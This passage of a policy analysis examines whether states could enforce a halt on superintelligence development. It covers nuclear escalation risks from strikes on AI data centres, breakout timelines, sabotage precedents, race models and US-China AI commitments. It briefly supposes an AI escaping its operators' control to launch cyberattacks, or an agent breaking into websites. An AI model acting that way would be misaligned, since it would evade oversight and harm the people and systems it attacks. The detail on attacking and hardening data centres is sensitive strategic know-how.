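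Leaders made most of these decisions mainly because they doubted that an attack would find everything or do more than delay the weapons program, and because they feared a long conventional war. Nuclear retaliation was usually a lesser concern, since the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and China had none until 1964. The same doubts apply to attacking an AI project, which a government could rebuild or move elsewhere. But American leaders also concluded that they could live with a Soviet or Chinese bomb, and a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to kill everyone could not conclude the same about it.

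### Why the record may mislead

Six attacks without nuclear use are far too few to show that the risk is small, or to tell whether *q* is 1 percent or 10 percent. If each attack had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 74 percent chance that none of the six led to one. At 10 percent each, that chance would have been 53 percent. Ruling out a 5 percent risk with 95 percent confidence would take 59 such attacks in a row without nuclear use.

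In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey studied why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. He found that leaders of the non-nuclear states took the nuclear danger seriously and limited their aims and methods to those they thought were unlikely to bring a nuclear reply. In 1973, for example, Egypt set out to seize a strip of land east of the Suez Canal, under the cover of its own air defences, and did not try to destroy Israel. Attacks that seemed likely to bring a nuclear reply were rare, so the historical record provides little evidence of how dangerous they would be.

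Some of the restraint came from how little was at stake. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) draws on about 200 threats made since 1918 to force another state to change its behaviour or give something up. Nuclear-armed states got their way about 20 percent of the time and other states about 32 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear threat over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the state making it more than losing the dispute would. Argentina's leaders, for example, had no reason to expect Britain to destroy Buenos Aires over the Falkland Islands.

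Some research suggests that an enforcer's own nuclear weapons would do little to make China or the United States shut down an AI project. A nuclear threat is easier to believe when a state is defending something vital, and a government that has defied the world to build superintelligence may well see the project as vital.

None of the six cases involved one great power striking deep inside another at something the victim's leaders thought would decide their country's future. The states under attack could also reverse most of their losses with conventional forces. Britain retook the Falklands, India recaptured most of its mountain posts, and Israel drove the Syrians back within days. If the United States destroyed a Chinese project that was months from superintelligence, China could rebuild the data centres but might never recover the lost time.

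China could still begin with conventional retaliation, perhaps against American data centres or bases in Japan. The risk of nuclear war would then grow with each exchange. American commanders would want to destroy the launchers firing at them, but some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American conventional campaign could threaten enough of China's nuclear forces that Chinese leaders would see nuclear use as their least bad choice.

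This problem could arise as early as the first hour of an attack because of where the targets are. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is hundreds of kilometres from the coast, so an American strike would have to get through Chinese air defences, probably by destroying some of them. One of China's three new fields of nuclear missile silos is in the same region, roughly 300 kilometres to the west. A Chinese officer tracking missiles headed for Inner Mongolia might have only minutes to decide whether they were aimed at the data centre or the silos.

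### How much risk each side would run

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon compares such a crisis to an auction. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. When both states have secure nuclear forces, they instead bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail even if its army is weaker.

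Suppose a government would lose *W* by backing down and *N* in a nuclear war. It should be willing to run any risk of war up to *W*/*N*. Let *N* be 100 for both sides. If China would lose 10 by giving up its project and the United States would lose 4 by letting it continue, China can accept a 10 percent risk of war and the United States only 4 percent. The United States should then back down, however many more aircraft and warheads it has. If American leaders come to believe the project has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster as bad as nuclear war, their limit rises to 20 percent and China should back down.

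Neither government knows how much risk of nuclear war the other will accept. American leaders might expect China to back down when that risk reaches 5 percent, while Chinese leaders expect the same of the United States. Both would then keep raising the risk past 5 percent, each waiting for the other to stop. A crisis is most dangerous when both sides care a great deal about the outcome, as they would if one was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other was sure that it would bring lasting security.

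Fearon argues that governments should not fear a rival's AI that much, because a state with AGI still could not safely invade a country that can destroy its cities. Building AGI first would therefore not bring the kind of dominance that could justify a preventive attack. If people imagine an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. He means this as a reason to doubt the premise, but Yudkowsky accepts something close to the premise and reaches much the same conclusion. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, which is the danger Yudkowsky cares about most. Fearon's argument therefore weakens the case for attacking out of fear of a rival, but not the case for using force to stop AI systems that might act on their own.

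In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND examines what might deter an attack on an AI project. He is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to carry much risk of a nuclear response. But it's possible that nobody, not even the government under attack, knows in advance where the threshold lies. Mueller also thinks that physically crippling America's large AI industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. The attacks least likely to start a nuclear war are therefore also the least likely to stop the project. In the earlier calculation, *e* and *q* tend to rise together, so an enforcer cannot get the success rate of a large campaign with only the nuclear risk of a small raid.

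A defender can try to lower the threshold for retaliation. Mueller mentions putting likely targets near civilians as one way to make retaliation more believable, since an attack would then seem more likely to escalate. A government determined to protect its project would therefore have a reason to ignore the advice of Hendrycks and his colleagues to build data centres far from cities. Threatening to wreck the attacker's own AI project might not deter an attack, since a country that is behind in the race could be glad to lose its weaker project if the leader lost its stronger one.

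The leading side could also have a motive to attack, because a country that already had AGI might want to keep its monopoly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider both states that might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves and states that want to deny them to a rival. Mueller points out that China might instead prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could, and concentrate on using the technology. In that case, bombing the laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to copy.

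### What players do in exercises

There has never been a race to superintelligence to learn from, so RAND is using games to study how one might unfold. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which the United States and China can each attack parts of the other's AI industry, with cyberattacks, military force or other means, to gain or keep a lead. The researchers want to learn when players resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater cannot yet provide a figure for *q*.

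An earlier set of RAND exercises shows more clearly how people might behave under pressure. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies start losing access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove it is responsible.

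Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They were willing to escalate although they knew little about what the system could do and could not tell whether the Chinese government, an AI out of its operators' control or someone else had launched the attacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in another RAND exercise also favoured more aggressive responses if they expected an advantage from being first.

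The players may have been bolder than a president would be because they had no real cities to lose. In the cyber exercise, they also mostly preferred sabotage and espionage, which fall well short of missile strikes. But they felt pressure because they believed an opportunity was about to close, and a real government would feel the same pressure if it thought a rival was weeks from superintelligence.

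### Whether AI could undo nuclear retaliation

A state would have the strongest motive to attack a rival's AI project if the project threatened to eliminate that state's nuclear deterrent. The foreign policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others.

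Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. The winner might prevail in more proxy wars, and if America came second it might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but its nuclear weapons would still protect its own territory. If deterrence does not survive, they argue, the race endangers everyone, because governments will take desperate measures to save their arsenals. A country that expected deterrence to survive would have much less reason to bomb a data centre.

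A disarming strike would first have to find the weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that superintelligent systems could use better sensors to locate even submarines and then send huge numbers of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, because the weapons are fairly simple machines that nobody can hack over a network, and seawater limits how far a submarine's noise can carry useful information, however capable the system analysing it.

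The attacker would also have to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers, each with one warhead. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 percent. If the chance for each launcher is 95 percent, the chance of destroying them all is less than 1 percent, and on average five survive. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the chance of success for its government. The defender could also use decoys to confuse the attacker's sensors.

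A cyberattack would be more worrying because one flaw in the command system might disable many launchers at once, and their chances of failing would no longer be independent. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. He recommends isolating nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they are today.

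A perfect missile defence would have the same effect as a disarming strike, since retaliation would fail, but Fearon considers it even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could hide small nuclear devices in enemy territory or near enemy ports. American missile defences are part of the reason Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances underwater.

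Fearon's case is persuasive for a country with a large and varied arsenal and time to improve it. It is weaker for North Korea, or for any state whose rival improves faster than its own navy can build quieter submarines. It also concerns what AI could do, but leaders will act on what they believe it can do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the RAND collection, warns that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

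Measures to protect a nuclear deterrent could make such a crisis worse. Goldstein and Salib note that, as far as is publicly known, only the American president can order a US nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones made assassination easy, the government might let more people give the order. Other countries might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. The Soviet Union built a partial version called Perimeter in the 1980s, designed to let a few officers in a protected bunker order a launch if the leadership had been destroyed. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention giving launch authority to more people, and it would not rule out a dead hand run by a simple timer, since a timer is not AI.

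A missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous in a country that had taken these precautions. A president who learns that one remote building is on fire can wait for more information. But if the same attack brought down the communications network, an officer with authority to launch might lose contact with the capital and believe that waiting would mean losing the weapons.

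## Could enforcement work in time?

An enforcer has to stop an open project before it succeeds, and then keep it stopped. The time available depends on how much computing power the project needs and how much its government already owns.

### How long a training run takes

During training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak speed, so a site with 100,000 of them performs about 4 × 10^19. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that at least one American company had passed by 2025, takes about 29 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, takes about 7 hours.

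The largest sites of 2026 are about ten times bigger. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July 2026. Its figure for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China is 130,000.

| Size of run | 100,000 H100s | Zhangbei (130,000) | Colossus 2 (1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 5 hours | 38 minutes |
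| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 22 days | 2.6 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 7.9 years | 6.1 years | 8.6 months |

Nobody knows which row, if any, superintelligence belongs in. But the last row is not far beyond present trends. Epoch AI has projected that within two years the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform nearly 10^28 operations in 100 days.

A project would take longer than the table shows, because the training run is only one part of it. Researchers also test ideas on smaller runs, repeat large runs that fail, and train the resulting model further. If experiments used three times as much compute as the final run, a 10^28 project would occupy Colossus 2 for nearly three years.

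Better algorithms shorten the time needed further. They usually cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. Suppose a government had only Zhangbei and wanted the result that 10^28 operations would give today. If it started at once, it would need 6.1 years. If it waited 1.7 years for better algorithms, the run would take 11 months, so it would finish in 2.6 years, including the wait, without buying more chips.

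A defiant government could also start from an existing model. The MIRI draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement, because developers have published many of them and nobody can recall the copies. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass that ceiling in 42 minutes. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because after that governments would have to control the system's use as well as new training.

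Other governments get much more warning if the project needs a data centre that does not exist yet. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Hyperion site had no working chips in December 2024 and is projected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would give rivals three years to watch it being built. If the training run fits into an existing site, the warning could be as short as the run itself. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a run that needs new construction this year may not need it next year.

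### How fast each tool works

| Tool | Case | Time to begin | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Cuba, 1962 | Days | 13 days |
| Diplomacy | Iran's nuclear programme, 2013–15 | Years of earlier talks | 20 months from interim to full deal |
| Sanctions | Iraq, 1990 | 4 days after it invaded Kuwait | No withdrawal after 5 months |
| Sanctions | European oil embargo on Iran, 2012 | About 5 months to take full effect | Interim deal nearly 17 months later |
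| Chip cut-off | Foreign memory for Chinese AI chips, 2024 | Immediate for new sales | Stocks lasted about two years |
| Cyber sabotage | Stuxnet, 2009–10 | At least two years of preparation | Months |
| Air strikes | Iran, June 2025 | Years of planning, an 18-hour flight | Immediate |

Diplomacy can work within days when both leaders fear a war, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. It usually takes far longer, but an interim deal can pause the disputed activity in the meantime. Under the agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent while the talks continued. A similar freeze on AI training would help an enforcer a great deal, provided that the other side did not improve its algorithms during the talks.

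Governments can impose sanctions quickly, but sanctions take time to hurt. The UN Security Council put an embargo on Iraq in August 1990, but Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait in January 1991, when a coalition went to war to remove them. The embargo on Iranian oil was more effective and helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, though Iran's election of a new president before the deal may also have helped. A chip cut-off would also be slow to take effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

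A cyberattack or an air strike can interrupt a training run within hours, but only if the attacker has already prepared it. The security company Symantec found that an early version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007, about two years before it did its main damage. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said after the 2025 strikes on Iran that two officers had studied its underground plant at Fordow for 15 years. Most data centres are much easier to attack than Fordow, but some have working chips within a year of breaking ground, which may leave little time to prepare.

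These durations fit poorly with the MIRI draft's preference for trying milder measures first. If diplomacy took two months and sanctions another 17, the enforcer would only consider force after 19 months, more than twice as long as Colossus 2 would need for a 10^28 FLOP training run. Enforcers would have to start everything at once, with sanctions and chip controls aimed at the project's later years and a faster measure in reserve for the run itself.

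### What attacks have achieved

Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage by computer. The worm reached the machines that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranian plant that used them to enrich uranium. It spun the centrifuges well above their normal speed and at other times slowed them almost to a stop, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

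How long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's nuclear program is disputed. Obama administration officials estimated 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger of the New York Times. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the effect was small at best, because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the attacks. Both could be partly right if that capacity would have grown faster without the worm. The engineers of an openly defiant AI project would be harder to surprise than those at Natanz were, because they would expect sabotage and look for it.

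Officials have also disagreed about how much delay physical attacks cause. On 22 June 2025, after nine days of Israeli air strikes, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site near Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of only a few months. The CIA's director said that key sites would take years to rebuild, and by early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

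Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Rebuilding a large plant takes longer than setting up a few hundred centrifuges elsewhere. Inspectors also no longer knew where Iran had its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so nobody will learn how long Iran would have needed if left alone.

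Iran's retaliation that spring provides the first evidence about data centres. On 1 March its drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres, so that a single failure should not disable the whole region. The attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payments services had outages. The explosions damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems then ruined more equipment.

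In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region down. AWS at first expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September, however, it announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It promised another report on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS said the damage was more than its backup systems could withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

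So a handful of drones closed some data centres for longer than the most pessimistic American estimate of the delay at Fordow. The war explains some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* notes that repairs were risky while fighting might resume and a chip shortage made replacements harder to get.

Disabling the data centres was much easier than stopping the work they hosted. Most customers had moved to AWS regions elsewhere before the Bahrain region went down, and some of the others restored their systems from backups. A government with spare data centres could do the same with an AI project. The Gulf sites were also general cloud facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from the episode how a nuclear-armed state would respond.

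### What makes an AI project harder to stop

The main product of a training run is the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which can be copied, unlike the centrifuges and uranium an enrichment plant needs. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Resuming an interrupted run requires saving several times as much data, but that still fits on a few hard drives.

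Suppose Colossus 2 is performing a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 26 days, and missiles destroy it on day 20. If the developers have a recent copy elsewhere and a second site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, they can finish in 23 more days instead of 6, a delay of 17 days. Without the copy, they would have to start again and would need 96 days, a delay of three months. The enforcer could not tell from satellite pictures whether the developers had a copy.

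The United States has many second sites. Epoch AI's figures and projections for autumn 2026 include more than 25 American sites, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a month. Many have spare capacity. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing and typically use 60 to 80 percent of it. Some of the rest covers maintenance, but a government could also free capacity by displacing commercial users.

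China has fewer large sites to attack, but destroying both Horinger and Zhangbei would still leave about nine-tenths of its estimated 2 million H100-equivalents working elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's Horinger site at only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Developers could also spread one run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. If slow connections between them halved their speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 58 days instead of 29. That delay would be tolerable because an attacker would have to find and hit 20 targets.

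The United Arab Emirates is already changing its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus because of Iranian attacks. The government had meant to build the campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi but will now probably spread it across the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and drone-jamming equipment, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. In April, Iran had released a video with a map of the campus and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". A great power that expected an attack could build the same protections on a larger scale and also defend its data centers with its own air force.

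### What makes it easier

However, a large AI project is very hard to hide. A plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under a megawatt. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the operators have to remove, so Epoch AI's analysts can often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, without secret intelligence.

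Putting a data centre inside a mountain does not solve this problem, because it still needs power lines and an outlet for its heat, which an attacker could hit without breaching the bunker. Repairs could be slow, since utilities have recently had to wait two years or more for large transformers. But the attack would leave the chips intact, and a government could power them with portable generators or truck them to another site.

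Epoch AI has more trouble finding data centres below 100 megawatts, and 5,000 H100s need less than a tenth of that power. Intelligence agencies can do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A project that needs millions of chips is therefore easier to detect than one that needs 100,000, which could be hidden among a country's ordinary computing.

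Chips are also scarce, at least for China. At its expected 2026 output, Huawei would need about eight weeks to replace the chips at Zhangbei, and much longer if an embargo had left it without foreign memory chips. Nvidia makes enough chips to refill Colossus 2 in 17 days, as long as Taiwan keeps shipping. Replacing the buildings would take longer. Colossus 2 had no working chips in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, so eight months is a reasonable guess for rebuilding a large site in peacetime.

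Eight months might be enough for a negotiation, but MIRI's researchers think a halt may have to last for decades. If each strike stopped a project for eight months, an enforcer would need 30 strikes to hold it back for 20 years. If each strike carried an independent 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the total risk would be about 45 percent. Even if each strike stopped the project for two years, the Pentagon's highest estimate for Iran, the total risk would be 18 percent.

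### Getting more warning

Governments could gain time by acting before anyone defies the limit. Breakout time, the time from open defiance to dangerous AI, depends on how many chips a country has kept and whether its researchers are still improving their algorithms. The table treats 10^28 FLOP as the dangerous amount of computation. Where research continues, it assumes that the defying government waits for better algorithms whenever that lets it finish sooner.

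| H100-equivalents left | Breakout time if research has stopped | If algorithms improve threefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 10,000 | 79 years | 5 years |

Removing nine out of ten chips makes breakout take ten times as long if research has stopped. If research continues, removing nine out of ten of the remaining 100,000 chips adds only about two years, because algorithms improve tenfold in that time. The limits on research that Scher and colleagues propose therefore matter as much as those on chips, although research is much harder for outsiders to observe and missile strikes cannot destroy what scientists have learned.

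Their draft does not require anyone to give up working chips. It gives countries 120 days to move their large clusters to declared sites, and it lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production so that nobody builds up a reserve. Consolidation gives the enforcer fewer places to watch but leaves breakout time unchanged, because the chips still exist. It could also help the defiant state, which would no longer have to gather its chips before a large run.

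Limits on how chips are wired together could slow that state down. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. To remove these limits at a site with a million chips, engineers would have to rewire nearly 8,000 groups. Inspectors would either see the work begin or be locked out, and either would be a warning. The rewiring might take weeks, which would be enough time for a prepared cyberattack but not for sanctions.

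Scher and colleagues concede that the chips their draft leaves in place could make breakout too quick for others to stop. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would be enough. But verification adds little if a country openly defies the limit, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the will to act within months. They think dismantling the chips and factories might extend breakout to a decade or more, which would give even slow sanctions time to work. However, the United States and China would have to scrap most of their AI chips while both still wanted the limit.

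## Do the strongest powers want limits, and would they keep them?

An agreement to scrap most AI chips would give enforcers years of warning, but the United States and China would first have to want one. They probably will only if both see advanced AI as a shared danger. A government that sees AI mainly as a prize will want limits only on its rival.

### When racing is the better choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to a single choice. Two countries each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into safety. One of them is certain to build it first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

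- *A* is what the first country gains, and *B* is the smaller amount the other country gains by using AGI later.
- *x* is a cautious country's chance of being first when its rival accelerates, and it is below one half. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is the cost that both countries pay if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

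A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. The extra chance of being first is then worth 0.2 × 60, or 12 points. The table shows what happens at two invented costs, 5 and 20, which fall on either side of that figure.

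| Choices | If the cost is 5 | If the cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 77 for the racer, 53 for the other | 62 for the racer, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 65 each | 50 each |

At a cost of 5, a country whose rival holds back gets 77 by racing and 70 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 65 by racing and 53 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 65, although they would have got 70 if both had held back. At a cost of 20, racing against a rival that holds back yields 62 instead of 70, so neither country gains by racing if the other holds back. But if its rival races, a country still gets 50 by racing and only 38 by holding back. The two could therefore end up either both holding back or both racing.

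With the same numbers, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than 12 divided by the cost. That chance must be above 60 percent if the cost is 20, but at a cost of 120 the threshold drops to 10 percent, which is close to the figure in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

One government's fear would not be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm at 20 and American leaders put it at 5. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. China's leaders can see this, so they accelerate too, although they think the race is dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assume both governments see the risks the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to later work.

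China has a reason to race in this example only because the cost in the model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the United States has accelerated, China adds nothing to the danger by joining in. If a second racer added another 15 points to the cost, China would do better by holding back, which would get it 38, than by racing, which would get it 35. Abraham and colleagues list the equal cost among the assumptions that others might change. They also assume that speed makes AGI riskier. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability, which would weaken the case for restraint.

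In the model, countries cannot choose to stop, because one of them always ends up building AGI. Restraint means developing AGI more slowly and carefully, as Amodei wants companies to do. The model therefore cannot show whether the United States and China would accept a ban like MIRI's.

In a second version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round, and both earn points in the meantime. Take the cost of 5 again, so that racing alone is worth 7 points more than caution once AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the countries can still keep to the baseline as long as they earn about 0.8 points a year more from caution than from racing until then. If the chance is 50 percent, they have to earn 7 points a year more. Other countries could supply some of that difference, for instance by selling chips only to countries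 that held back. But the benefits they would need to offer grow about ninefold as the yearly chance of AGI rises from 10 to 50 percent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. The two economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but in a single round each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both choose it. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is especially discouraging because repetition can sustain cooperation in simpler games.

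Only Root's last version includes something that could give both governments a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. It adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, AI systems with the wrong aims, and the spread of AGI to more countries. Such a bargain might be closer to the NPT than to a ban on both powers, because each could agree to keep AGI from other countries while continuing its own work.

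Mazarr would dispute the starting point, because he doubts that sabotage on the necessary scale is possible without nuclear weapons. If he is right, sabotage is less attractive than in Root's first round. But in both RAND papers, cooperation depends on the two governments believing that AGI could harm them whoever builds it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 (Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. AI came up repeatedly, and each government has published its own account of what they agreed.

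The September meeting produced the only written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese texts. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, published a day later, has almost the same terms but uses the name China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

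The American name for the dialogue is misleading because the Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". The dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds humans. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint, but it has kept its own.

The governments still have to decide what the incident channel will be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on when to notify each other. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A working channel would not oblige either government to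 stop a training run, but it could help in a crisis over sabotage, because a government whose data centre had failed could ask its rival about it before retaliating.

The November understanding is less formal. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements.

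According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is much vaguer than Bessent's version.

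"Involved" could also mean very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control over the decision.

| Date | Commitment | Where it appears | What it restricts |
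|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after a meeting between Biden and Xi | One military use of AI |
| September 2026 | Regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Written texts from both governments | Nothing |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Written texts from both governments | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Military uses of AI, in terms nobody has defined |

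None of these commitments limits how much compute either country may use for training or what research its scientists may do. The only international restrictions that meaningfully constrain development are one-sided American controls on which chips China can buy or rent. Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA reported his remarks).

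### A prize or a danger

Trump's own statements treat AI mainly as a prize. In his speech to the APEC summit on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

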